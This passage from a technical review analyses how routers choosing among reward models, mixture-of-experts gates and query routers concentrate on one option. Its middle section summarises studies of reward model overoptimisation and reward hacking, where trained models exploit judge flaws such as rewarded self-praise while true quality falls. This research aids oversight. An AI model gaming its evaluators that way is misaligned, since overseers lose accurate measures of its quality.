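The online router, which learned from the loss alone, beat random choice by 1.2 points, or about 35 pairs. It was still two points below the best single model and slightly below the second best, which was right on 85.88 per cent of pairs. The router trained on human labels did much better without any online feedback. Adding that feedback raised accuracy by another 0.31 points, or nine pairs. Most of BayesianRouter's accuracy in this test therefore came from people's earlier judgments of which responses were better.

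The online router's low score has at least two possible causes. Its feedback may favour the wrong evaluators, or it may favour the right ones but be too noisy to learn from in a replay of about 46 batches. The two comparison versions in the table help to separate these causes. In the fuller version, all four reward models label every pair, and the program computes the loss that each label would produce. The router still chooses one model, but its reward is 1 if that model's loss is no higher than the average of the four, and 0 otherwise. This change alone raised the router's accuracy from 85.68 to 87.72 per cent.

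The improvement is surprising because the comparison doesn't use human labels either. Its reward still measures agreement with the language model. A pair has only two possible labels, so the chosen model gets a reward of 0 only if it contradicts the language model's leaning and at least one other reward model sides with that leaning. But the comparison removes the variation in loss that arises because the language model leans more strongly on some pairs than on others. In this replay, noise therefore explains more of the online router's poor accuracy than the bias towards agreement does.

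However, the conditions were favourable. Each of the four reward models was right on between 78 and 88 per cent of the pairs, so the language model mostly learned correct leanings from their labels, and Wu and Lu had left out the pairs that all four got wrong. Even so, the fuller comparison beat the best single model by just two pairs. A router that sent nearly every pair to that model would have scored about the same. Calling every reward model on every pair also loses the efficiency gained by routing.

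### Training against one evaluator

The replay used fixed responses, so the language model could not adapt them to a reward model's flaws. In ordinary training, the language model writes the responses itself. If one evaluator supplies most of the labels, the model may learn to produce whatever that evaluator overrates. This becomes overoptimisation when further training raises the scores the evaluator gives but lowers the real quality of the responses.

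Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave the classic demonstration. Human labels are expensive, so they let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score. It first rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of n responses according to the proxy, the gold score followed

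R(d) = d(a − bd)

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy, and d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's output has moved from its starting point. The score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning, the curve was R(d) = d(a − b log d). Larger proxies and more preference data delayed the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, so the training method of the two routers offers no protection.

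Training an evaluator on more data only slowly raises the limit on how much a model can gain by optimising against it. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a bound on this gain that grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence the designers allow. Once K is well above log M, moving the model further brings no benefit and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. In experiments over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the best gold score. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the score clearly grew much more slowly than √M.

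Recent work with language models as judges shows the same divergence. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to satisfy lists of grading criteria, with one judge deciding which criteria each response met. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the judge had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. The panel can make mistakes, but its results on medical questions are consistent with those from a separate benchmark, HealthBench, on which the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had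 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

This did not show up in the weak judge's own scores. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or very near the final checkpoint, so a router that relied on that score would have had no signal to switch to another judge. The two judges also made the same types of error in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. Switching between them would have reduced the number of errors without removing any particular kind.

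In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases so that they didn't have to decide what counts as an error. They scored each response with an ordinary judge and added a bonus of 0.5 if the response had a certain feature, such as self-praise or a particular word. In six of eight combinations of bias and dataset, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell. After training with the self-praise bonus, Qwen3-4B scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

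These biases were harmful even though they were perfectly consistent, which matters for the defence of LASeR. The time they took to emerge varied greatly. A feature that was about equally common in good and bad responses took over after 68 steps in one run, while a feature that was much rarer in good responses took 478 steps in another. This suggests that a flaw that tends to accompany good work is likely to spread early, while the evaluator that rewards it still looks reliable.

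In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) alternated between training a language model and retraining its reward model on preferences between the latest responses. The fresh preference data narrowed the gap between the proxy and gold scores over four rounds but didn't close it. LASeR and BayesianRouter keep their reward models fixed, so they can only switch to another model in the pool. Switching late may not be enough, because when Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's language model, an overoptimised model often failed to recover, even under a retrained reward model. Their language model had only 410 million parameters, and larger ones may recover more easily.

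### How the router's preference could strengthen itself

All of these experiments used a fixed evaluator or a fixed schedule for replacing it. With a router, the language model's adaptation also changes the feedback that determines which evaluator comes next. We can use the DPO loss to estimate how strong this effect could be.

Consider a kind of pair on which evaluators A and B always disagree. Let A label a fraction s of these pairs and B the rest, and let m be the margin in A's favour, with β at 1. Each label from A pushes the margin up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and each label from B pushes it down with a force of σ(m). The forces balance when σ(m) = s, which means

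m = log(s/(1 − s))

Since the loss is exactly m higher when a label contradicts the model than when it agrees, this is also the difference between the losses on B's labels and A's. The difference is zero when the evaluators have equal shares, 0.41 when A labels 60 per cent of the disputed pairs, and 2.20 when A labels 90 per cent. A larger share gives A a larger advantage whether or not A is right, and that advantage tends to make the router increase A's share again.

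Using every evaluator equally doesn't protect a specialist either. Suppose a pool has four evaluators, and only one of them is right on some kind of pair. If the router uses all four equally, three quarters of the labels on those pairs are wrong, and the model learns to favour the wrong answer. The model's loss is then 1.39 on each of the specialist's labels and only 0.29 on each of the others', so the specialist looks like the worst evaluator for those pairs.

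The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that the model generalises perfectly across similar pairs and trains to equilibrium. Real routers also cap the reward at 1, and the average advantage is small if evaluators disagree on few pairs. If they disagree on 10 per cent of pairs and A has a 60 per cent share, it is only 0.04. LASeR uses a new reference model in each round, which resets the margins to zero, so the advantage has to build up again, although the router keeps its records of earlier rewards.

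The published data on actual routers are sparse and don't show a runaway effect. Nguyen and colleagues plotted the average reward that each reward model earned during training on GSM8K. The rewards levelled off after six to eight rounds, with Qwen and Zephyr ahead of the others. These two also gave the best results on GSM8K when used alone, so their lead may reflect real quality. But Qwen also agreed with Zephyr more than with the other two models, at least on MMLU, where its agreement score was 0.77 with Zephyr, 0.58 with Eurus and 0.43 with OLMo. Labels from either Qwen or Zephyr would therefore have made the other look better, whether or not the labels were correct.

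Experiments have measured the harm from training against one flawed evaluator and shown that the loss is a weak guide to which evaluators are accurate. The loss favours agreement because of how its formula is defined. The remaining step, that a growing share widens an evaluator's advantage and so increases its share further, is an inference. The collapse that Wu and Lu saw in LinUCB would fit this inference, but they attribute it to scarce observations and similar contexts, which could produce the same result without feedback from the language model. The version of their router that compares all four reward models already computes the loss under each model's label for every pair. Logging those losses with the shares would show whether the advantage grows as the formula implies.

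## Expert collapse in mixture-of-experts networks

Researchers have described a similar self-reinforcing loop among the experts inside neural networks since at least 2013. Its cause is different, because an expert that the router often chooses gets more training and actually improves. Most of the evidence below concerns experts inside networks, and only part of it applies to evaluators.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

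A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary layer, every token goes through the same sub-network. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built a layer with up to thousands of experts and a gating network, or gate, which acts as the router. The output of the layer is

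y = G₁(x)E₁(x) + G₂(x)E₂(x) + … + G_n(x)E_n(x)

where x is the list of numbers that represents the token, E₁(x) is the first expert's output and G₁(x) is the weight that the gate gives it. The gate computes a score for each expert, keeps the k highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to one. All other experts get a weight of zero. If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the network doesn't run the others at all.

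Using only a few experts for each token lets a network hold many more parameters without doing more work per token. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), the language model Kimi K2 has 384 experts to choose from and uses eight for each token, so only 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters are active at a time.

After each batch, the training program compares the network's predictions with the correct tokens and adjusts every weight in the gate and the experts that contributed to the error. An expert's score rises if its output would have reduced the error more than the blend did. An expert gets no update from tokens that the gate didn't send to it.

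### How favoured experts pull ahead

In *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013) trained a network with two layers of experts on handwritten digits shifted to random positions. Under ordinary training, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the rest. Those examples raised these experts' weights, so they trained more and their weights rose again. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues found that their gate kept selecting the same few experts, and they gave the same explanation.

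The experts within each of Eigen's layers had the same design and differed only in their starting values, so none should have had a lasting advantage. To stop the loop, Eigen and colleagues barred any expert whose running total of weight was too far above average, then lifted this limit for a final phase of training. After training, the first-layer experts had divided the images by the position of the digit, and the second-layer experts by which digit it was. This suggests that early accidents cause collapse, and that a network can keep a useful division of labour once it has one.

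The same feedback can also create that division of labour. If training on one kind of input improves an expert only on that kind, the gate learns to send it more of that kind, and other experts can become better on other kinds. Shazeer and colleagues call this a virtuous cycle. Collapse becomes more likely when training on any input improves an expert on all inputs, which is plausible early in training, when the experts have learned almost nothing.

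### A toy model of the loop

A toy model shows how fast such a loop can run. It describes no particular network and ignores differences between inputs. Take two equally capable experts, and let d be the gate's score for the favourite minus its score for the other. The favourite's share is σ(d), where σ is the function from the DPO loss. In each step, the favourite learns in proportion to its share σ(d) and the other in proportion to 1 − σ(d), so the favourite's lead in learning grows by 2σ(d) − 1. Suppose the gate's scores reflect half of that gain:

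new d = d + 0.5 × (2σ(d) − 1)

With a share of 51 per cent, d starts at 0.040. The first step adds 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, which raises the share to 51.25 per cent.

| Step | Favourite's share (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 51.0 |
| 5 | 53.0 |
| 10 | 59.2 |
| 15 | 75.0 |
| 20 | 94.1 |
| 24 | 99.0 |

The lead grows by about 25 per cent per step while it is small, so the loop looks harmless at first and then speeds up. A smaller head start only delays the result, and starting at 50.1 per cent instead of 51 adds about ten steps. If the experts don't learn, the added term is zero and the share stays at 51 per cent.

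Kiselev (2026), in *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router*, analyses a more general version, in which the scores also decay towards zero and one expert may have an outside advantage. With a for the strength of the reinforcement, γ for the rate of decay and h for the outside advantage, the change in d is

a(2σ(d/T) − 1) − γd + h

T is the gate's temperature, and a higher value makes its choices more even. If h is zero, the equal split is stable as long as a is no greater than 2γT. Above that threshold, the gate moves to one of two unequal states, and which one depends on small chance differences. The toy model has a = 0.5, T = 1 and no decay. With a decay rate γ of 0.25 or more, it would return to an even split, while at a rate of 0.2 the favourite's share would settle at about 86 per cent.

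The unequal states are also hard to correct. At a decay rate of 0.2, the neglected expert would need an outside advantage of more than 0.031 per step to overturn the favourite's lead. An expert with a smaller advantage could therefore be the better choice and still remain in the minority indefinitely.

Kiselev also trained a small network with two experts, each able to fit only a straight line. The data followed one line on the left and a different line on the right. Without a strong outside push, the network used both experts and put the boundary near the middle. A large enough push towards one expert made the network collapse onto it, and the error rose because one line then had to fit both halves. A clear difference between kinds of input can therefore limit the loop, at least in a network this small.

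### Concentration among frozen experts

In the toy model, the share doesn't move unless the experts learn, but real gates can concentrate even when the experts are frozen. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts*, combined several finished LoRA modules, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a large model to one subject or task. They froze the modules and trained only the gates that blend their outputs. During training, the gates gave more and more weight to a module that had done well early. In one example with three modules, that module had an average weight of 68 per cent, which makes an effective number of between 1.9 and 2.3, well short of collapse.

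Wu and colleagues report that the other modules lost influence on the output, but they did not test whether the favoured module's high weight was justified. A gate over frozen experts may have found the best blend. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026) prove in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* that, once the error is low enough, such a gate approaches the blend closest to the target. If that blend doesn't need some of the experts, their weights shrink towards zero without making the output less accurate.

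The formulas of Xu and colleagues also imply a second, less benign cause. When a gate blends all its experts, each expert's score changes in proportion to its current weight times its advantage over the blend. Suppose three experts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are equally useful while the third is worse by one unit. The first two are each 0.2 better than the blend, and the third is 0.8 worse. Their scores therefore change in proportion to +0.10, +0.06 and −0.16, so the first expert pulls further ahead of the second without being any better. LinUCB and Thompson sampling don't share this effect because they update their estimates by a different rule.

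The same proportionality makes neglect hard to reverse. If two experts are frozen and the neglected one has a constant advantage, the time it needs to reach half the weight is roughly inversely proportional to its starting weight. Compared with starting from 10 per cent, starting from 1 per cent takes about eight times as long, and starting from 0.1 per cent takes about 76 times as long.

Letting the experts learn prevents complete collapse in one of their models. Its experts all share one target, and the gate blends them all. Once the experts fit the target, the error disappears and the gate stops changing, while each expert still has some weight. This doesn't contradict Shazeer's observation, because the remaining weights can be tiny, and in a layer that runs only the top few experts, an expert with little weight may get no updates.

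Xu and colleagues also measured recovery in a real network with six layers, eight experts per layer and no balancing loss. They lowered one expert's average probability to between 0.5 and 4 per cent, resumed training, and counted the steps until it returned to 5 per cent. The average was 796 steps, even though they counted runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 as 1,024, so some experts do recover without a balancing loss.

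### Representation collapse

Researchers also use "collapse" for a different problem, which can occur even when a network uses its experts evenly. In *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022) examine how training the gate changes each token's internal representation, or hidden state, h. The gate scores expert i by the product h·e_i, where e_i is a learned vector for that expert. Training adjusts both h and e_i. Part of the adjustment to h is always a weighted sum of the expert vectors, so it pulls hidden states towards the experts that process them.

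With N experts, these pulls can point in at most N independent directions. Chi and colleagues trained a network with 32 experts and hidden states of 768 numbers, so the pulls drew the hidden states towards a small part of the available space. Tokens that go to the same expert become more alike, which makes it harder for later layers to tell them apart.

"On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts" reports that routing can pull the representations of different tokens toward those of the experts, making them too similar. Training included a balancing loss, so this problem is separate from unequal use of the experts. To weaken the pull, the paper's method compares tokens with experts in a 16-dimensional space and removes differences in vector length. This raised the average score on seven language-understanding tests from 63.8 to 65.3, compared with 61.4 for a network without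 experts.

The two kinds of collapse need not occur together. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss, an open language model from OpenAI, can activate exactly the same experts while reading unrelated prompts. They suspect that the model's fixed way of starting a response makes its hidden states similar at that stage. But similar hidden states were not enough to cause identical expert activation in models that don't already show it. The experts that gpt-oss hardly used while reading mattered a great deal once it began to write, so measuring at only one stage can misidentify the experts a network needs.

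Representation collapse has no direct counterpart in LASeR, because updates to its router don't change the language model's hidden states, which the router takes as input. BayesianRouter, however, scores each reward model with a product of the same form, h·e_k. If its designers trained the encoder that produces h together with the vectors e_k, a similar pull could arise, and with four reward models it would span at most four dimensions.

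### Information in rarely used experts

A rarely used expert isn't necessarily dispensable. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how often DeepSeek-V2-Lite used each expert on a set of mathematics questions. A few experts handled more than 10 per cent of tokens each, and many handled less than 2 per cent. They then removed the least-used quarter of the experts from two other networks. The table compares the results on mathematics tests with those from keeping all the experts but using half as many per token.

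| Network | Average of seven tests (%) | GSM8K (%) | MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, unchanged | 77.9 | 78.0 | 92.0 |
| 24 of 32 experts kept | 64.5 | 49.6 | 83.3 |
| All kept, 2 per token instead of 4 | 70.3 | 70.8 | 88.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, unchanged | 79.7 | 82.6 | 94.3 |
| 48 of 64 experts kept | 69.4 | 49.0 | 93.2 |
| All kept, 3 per token instead of 6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 92.3 |

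Removing the least-used experts lowered both networks' scores by more than ten points on average. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the score fell 34 points on GSM8K but only one point on MultiArith. Using half as many experts per token had nearly the same effect on each score, so GSM8K may be sensitive to any disturbance rather than dependent on specialists among the removed experts. The evidence for specialization is stronger in GPT-OSS-20B, where removing the least-used experts lowered scores much more than halving the number used per token.

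Part of the loss may also come from the disruption itself. After the removal, the gate sends tokens to experts that did not train on them, and He, Ding and colleagues mention no retraining before the tests. The results support the claim that rarely used experts contribute something, but they don't show how much of that contribution is specialist knowledge.

Experts that receive few tokens tend to get little training during fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task. If the gate sends a fraction p of T tokens to an expert, that expert gets about pT updates. Over 10,000 tokens, an expert with a 10 per cent share gets about 1,000 updates, and one with a 0.5 per cent share gets about 50.

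He, Ding and colleagues responded with a method called ExpertCondenser. It keeps two experts in each layer permanently active, so they process every token and get an update each time, though the gate still determines how much weight they have. The other experts compete for the remaining places, and adjustable biases push those less relevant to the task towards inactivity. The permanent experts are meant to absorb useful information that would otherwise stay scattered among rarely used ones.

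After fine-tuning on about 7,000 mathematics problems, four networks scored between 1.0 and 3.3 points higher on average with ExpertCondenser than with DenseMixer, the best competing method. The permanent places accounted for much of this gain. Without them, the average score fell from 63.4 to 59.4 per cent for Qwen1.5-MoE and from 73.1 to 71.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

These gains show that the permanent experts learned the task well. It is less clear whether they absorbed information from the rarely used experts, because an expert that trains on every token would improve anyway. The method also did not preserve much knowledge outside the task. After fine-tuning on common-sense questions, OLMoE's average mathematics score fell from 17.8 to 11.9 per cent with ExpertCondenser and to 11.3 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning.

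### How far the comparison with evaluators holds

The loop that Eigen and colleagues described requires that options improve when the router chooses them. A frozen reward model gives the same score to the same response no matter how many items it has processed, so this loop cannot occur in LASeR or BayesianRouter. The language model could create another loop by adapting to the labels it receives, but that loop would work through the feedback and leave the evaluators unchanged.

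The remaining problem is that the router gets little information about evaluators it rarely uses. Suppose a router sends 97 per cent of 10,000 items to one evaluator and 1 per cent to each of three others and, unlike a real router, can see after each choice whether the verdict was right. If every evaluator is right 80 per cent of the time, the router's estimate of accuracy has a standard error of 0.4 points for the favourite and 4 points for each of the others. In a slice of 100 items, it would typically try each of the others about once.

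A router that overrates an evaluator will keep choosing it, see disappointing results and lower its estimate. Underrating doesn't correct itself, because the router rarely chooses the evaluators it underrates. A router can therefore get stuck on one evaluator even when all of them are frozen, as in the simplified case of LinUCB. The LinUCB collapse that Wu and Lu reported fits this account, but the evidence from mixture-of-experts networks doesn't test it, because scarce information and unequal training occur together in those networks.

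Neglect also has different consequences for experts and reward models. An expert that the gate does not select from the start remains poorly trained, so favouring another expert eventually becomes the correct choice. A neglected reward model keeps its ability, so leaving it out is a mistake, and the failures that only it can catch go unnoticed. But it can catch them as soon as the router calls it again, whereas an undertrained expert would first have to learn.

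The collapse rate of mixture-of-experts networks is also a poor guide to the collapse rate of routers that choose evaluators. A gate learns from an enormous number of tokens, with the correct answer available for each one. The routers in LASeR and BayesianRouter learned from far fewer choices and had only an indirect signal of which ones were good.

The comparison becomes close when evaluators learn together with the router, as in the robotics reward model that Yuan and colleagues built. It would also be close if developers updated evaluators on the items they receive. If a company regularly retrained each safety monitor on confirmed failures from the items it had handled, a monitor that received 97 per cent of the items would get nearly all the new examples. It would then improve faster than the others, and a router that detected the improvement would send it even more items.

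Such a loop would probably run slowly, because the evaluators stay frozen between updates. If each step of the toy model stands for one round of retraining, the favourite's share takes 24 rounds to rise from 51 to 99 per cent. If the gate's scores reflect only a twentieth of the gain in learning instead of half, it takes about 220. Developers would have time to notice the trend if they recorded the shares.

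Retraining the favoured evaluator on common items might also make it better at rare ones, in which case concentrating items on it would do less harm. But OLMoE got worse at mathematics after fine-tuning on common-sense questions, which shows that training on one kind of item can reduce ability on another. An evaluator could therefore become more accurate overall, be assigned more items as a result, and get worse at the rare items that now reach it.

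## How routers trained on labelled data settle on the best average choice

A router can also concentrate on one option without a feedback loop. A router trained once on labelled results for every option, as SafeRoute was, may send nearly everything to the option with the best average result. Most of the evidence comes from query routing, so it applies to evaluators only under certain conditions.

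### Averages and item-specific differences

Most of these routers compute a score for each option on each item and choose the option with the highest. Any such score splits into two parts:

score of option k on item x = m_k + r_k(x)

Here m_k is the option's average score over all items, and r_k(x) is the difference between its score on item x and that average. If option A averages 80 and option B averages 75, the router picks B only for items where r_B(x) exceeds r_A(x) by more than 5. If there are no such items, the router picks A every time, even though it examines each item.

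A router trained to minimise squared error learns to predict each option's expected result from what it can observe about the item. When the observable features carry little information about which option will succeed, training keeps the item-specific part of the prediction small. If they carry none, the best prediction for each option is its average result, and the most accurate policy is to always choose the option with the best average.

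*When Routing Collapses* (Lai et al., February 2026) uses this split to explain why query routers overuse expensive models. One of its test sets, RouterBench, contains recorded answers from 11 language models. Once the budget allowed it, several routers sent nearly every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive of the 11. An oracle, which uses the recorded results to choose the cheapest of the best-performing models for each query, sent GPT-4 fewer than 20 per cent of the queries.

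They then looked at cases where an expensive model and a cheaper one did equally well, and calculated the percentage in which the router scored the expensive one higher. The table shows this percentage for the full score and for each part alone.

| Type of router | Full score | Averages only | Item-specific part only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (predicts each model's result) | 97.6 | 98.6 | 46.0 |
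| Nearest neighbours (looks up similar queries) | 78.8 | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| Pairwise ranking | 81.6 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Classification (names the winning model) | 53.0 | 56.6 | 48.4 |

In the first three types, the lean towards expensive models comes from the averages, and the item-specific part is close to random. The nearest-neighbour router shows how this can happen. It averages each model's results over the training queries most similar to the new one, and if it uses enough of them, the result is nearly the average over all the training queries. The lean grew stronger as Lai and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood. Classification is an exception because its averages depend on how often each model was labelled the winner, which need not follow quality or price.

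A controlled test supports this explanation. When Lai and colleagues gave the models random scores, the more expensive of two equally good models came out ahead half the time. Adding a small bonus based on each model's average quality raised this to between 68 and 79 per cent on four benchmarks, and shuffling the same bonuses among the models brought it back to about half. The routers also overused GPT-4 on the queries they had trained on, so poor generalisation to new queries doesn't explain the overuse.

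These percentages cover only ties, where either model would do, so they measure a router's bias but not how much accuracy it loses. On RouterBench, the loss was mainly financial. Lai and colleagues built a router that breaks ties in favour of the cheaper model, and it matched GPT-4's accuracy at 89 per cent of the cost. Its best accuracy was almost the same as that of the best competing routers. Trying to correct the bias by removing the averages from the scores often led to worse answers.

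### When one label dominates the training data

A router that learns to name the right option, instead of scoring each one, can collapse because one label is much more common than the others. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, Garg and Sagtani (2026) trained three routers to choose among four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which ranged from 2 to 31 billion parameters. A judge graded every model's answer to 12,000 everyday instructions. The label for each instruction was the smallest model whose answer got full marks, and in 79.3 per cent of cases this was the smallest of the four.

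On 3,000 new instructions, the three routers chose the model given by the label 79.27, 79.30 and 79.40 per cent of the time. Always choosing the smallest model would have scored 79.3 per cent. Recall is the fraction of the items labelled for a model that the router sends to it. It was zero for the other three models, except that one router sent 3.6 per cent of the second-largest model's items to it. Replacing the features with random numbers or shuffling the labels gave the same accuracy.

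The largest model was the right label in 4.2 per cent of cases, and the smallest was right about 19 times as often. By Bayes' rule, the router should choose the largest only if an instruction's features are at least 19 times as likely among instructions that need that model as among those the smallest can handle. Features such as length and punctuation, which two of the routers used, rarely provide evidence that strong.

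The features Garg and Sagtani gave their router were only weakly informative, and the skewed labels would have mattered less with better features. When they weighted the four labels equally in training, the router used all four models, but its accuracy fell to 41.6 per cent. Its recall ranged from 9.3 to 54.8 per cent across the four labels and averaged 31 per cent, while random guessing would average 25. Garg and Sagtani nevertheless conclude that the label proportions alone caused the collapse and that the task is learnable with a different objective.

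This router settled on the smallest model because its labels favoured economical models. A router can therefore settle on the weakest option as the "best average" choice if its designers' criterion favours that option. On a different kind of item, medical exam questions, the router scored only 39.2 per cent, while the largest model scored 83.3 per cent.

Such labels depend heavily on how the designers break ties. When several models answer a query correctly but the label can name only one, a fixed rule always picks the same kind of model. *RouterWorld* (2026), for example, trains one of its routers to name the fastest model that answered correctly. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Tie*, argue that single labels push a router to rely too much on one model. They instead use graded labels, which divide the credit among all the models that answered correctly, based on how well each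 does on similar queries.

### How much routers learn about individual items

A router can avoid collapse if it has informative features and results for every option. *OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes each request with 424 numbers that capture properties such as its length and meaning, and fits a separate linear predictor for each of ten language models. Without these features, the router had only each model's average result to use, and it sent every request to DeepSeek-chat, the best single choice in the pool. With them, it used all ten models and sent about 32 per cent of requests to DeepSeek-chat.

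The wider spread also produced better results. On a scale that combines accuracy and cost, always using DeepSeek-chat scored 70.31 and the router with features scored 74.05, while choosing perfectly for every prompt would have scored 80.72. But that router was fitted to the test prompts to indicate what the method could achieve. The version that had not trained on them scored 72.08.

The router's choices often depended on narrow margins. When Bao and colleagues reworded the prompts, the router switched to another model in 16.7 per cent of cases. They then added a rule that picks the model with the better average whenever the top two scores are within 0.02 of each other. Switching fell to 2.4 per cent, and the router's score dropped by 0.86 points. Developers who want consistent decisions therefore have a reason to rely more on the averages, as would developers of a safety monitor whose verdict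 should not depend on wording.

Larger comparisons suggest that routers learn which model suits each kind of query but little beyond that. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) tested routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models and found that several of them, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) quotes averages from that benchmark, in which the best single model scored 68.01 and the best router 71.94. Choosing the best model for each dataset with hindsight would have given 73.10, and choosing perfectly for each query 91.64. The best router therefore gained 3.9 points over the best single model, about three quarters of the gain from knowing the best model for each dataset but only a sixth of the gain from perfect choice for each query.

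*The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied the remaining gap by testing 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average, and a simple nearest-neighbour lookup was among the leaders. A perfect router would have beaten the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 points, depending on the benchmark, and the best actual router by 10.6 to 29.4 points.

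They examined 12 of these routers on hard queries, which only a few of the available models answer correctly. The routers chose each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, favouring the model with the best overall record, even though correct answers to hard queries were spread more evenly across the models. Hard queries made up 8.5 to 43 per cent of each benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 per cent of the gap between the routers' performance and that of perfect choice. On a benchmark with nine models, at most three could answer a hard query, so a random pick would have been right no more than a third of the time. The nearest-neighbour router was right 34 per cent of the time, and the typical learned router did slightly worse.

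Not all of these routers had collapsed. On one benchmark, pairs of them chose different models for 16 to 70 per cent of queries, so at least some must have spread their choices widely. Yet their accuracy typically differed by only 0.27 points, because when two routers disagreed, each picked the better model about equally often. On RouterBench, they disagreed on at most 19.4 per cent of queries, presumably because most of them relied heavily on GPT-4. The item-specific part of a score can therefore be large enough to change a router's choices without improving them.

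Lu and colleagues also tested whether more training would help. They increased the number of labelled queries from 23,027 to 302,371, used a larger model to represent the queries, and fine-tuned that model for routing. These changes together raised the average accuracy of eight routers by 1.24 points, and the extra data alone contributed 0.47. The routers still scored more than 13 points below perfect choice. Lu and colleagues suspect that the query alone doesn't contain enough information, and suggest that routers may need to see part of each model's attempt at an answer.

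Some of the gap could be luck. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a weaker model may succeed where the best one fails only because of the particular answers in the data. Lu and colleagues checked this by collecting ten answers per model and counting a query as solved if most were right. About 93 per cent of the gap remained, so luck explains little of it. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* raises the caveat alongside its finding that, with cost ignored, none of the routers it tested beat the best single model on kinds of queries absent from their training data.

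### A specialist on a rare slice

A worked example with evaluators shows why a rare slice is especially likely to go to the wrong one. Bao and colleagues fit each of their predictors by ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients so that the router does not read too much into a few examples. The coefficients are

θ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀr

where X holds the features of the training items, r holds one option's results and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose, as a simplification, that the only feature is 1 for items in some slice and 0 for all others, and that r records how far each result lies above or below the option's overall average. If the training data contain n items from the slice, and the average deviation on them is d, the coefficient is

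θ = d × n/(n + λ)

The penalty thus shrinks the item-specific part towards zero, and it shrinks it most when n is small.

Let evaluator B be 5 points less accurate than evaluator A on average but 30 points more accurate on the slice. The true item-specific difference in B's favour is then 35 points. With λ at 100, B's score minus A's score on the slice is

−5 + 35 × n/(n + 100)

| Labelled examples from the slice | Fraction of the difference that survives | B's score minus A's | Evaluator chosen |
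|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.048 | −3.3 | A |
| 16 | 0.138 | −0.2 | A |
| 17 | 0.145 | +0.1 | B |
| 100 | 0.500 | +12.5 | B |

The router chooses B on the slice where B is better only if it has at least 17 labelled examples from that slice. In general, the number of examples, n, must exceed λ times B's average deficit divided by its advantage on the slice, which here is 100 × 5/30, or 16.7. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 items appears about five times in a training set of 5,000, so the router would send every such item to A. The designers would need about 17,000 labelled items for the router to choose B. Sending the rare items to A instead lowers average accuracy by only 0.03 points.

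The value of 100 for λ is only illustrative. A weaker penalty would let the router switch to B sooner where B is stronger, but it would also make the router more sensitive to chance differences. Suppose that on an ordinary slice A is right 85 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. With only five labelled examples, B gets more of them right than A about a quarter of the time. If the data contain many such slices, a router with almost no penalty would wrongly assign about a quarter of them to B. Shrinkage prevents these mistakes, but it also causes the router to miss some real specialists.

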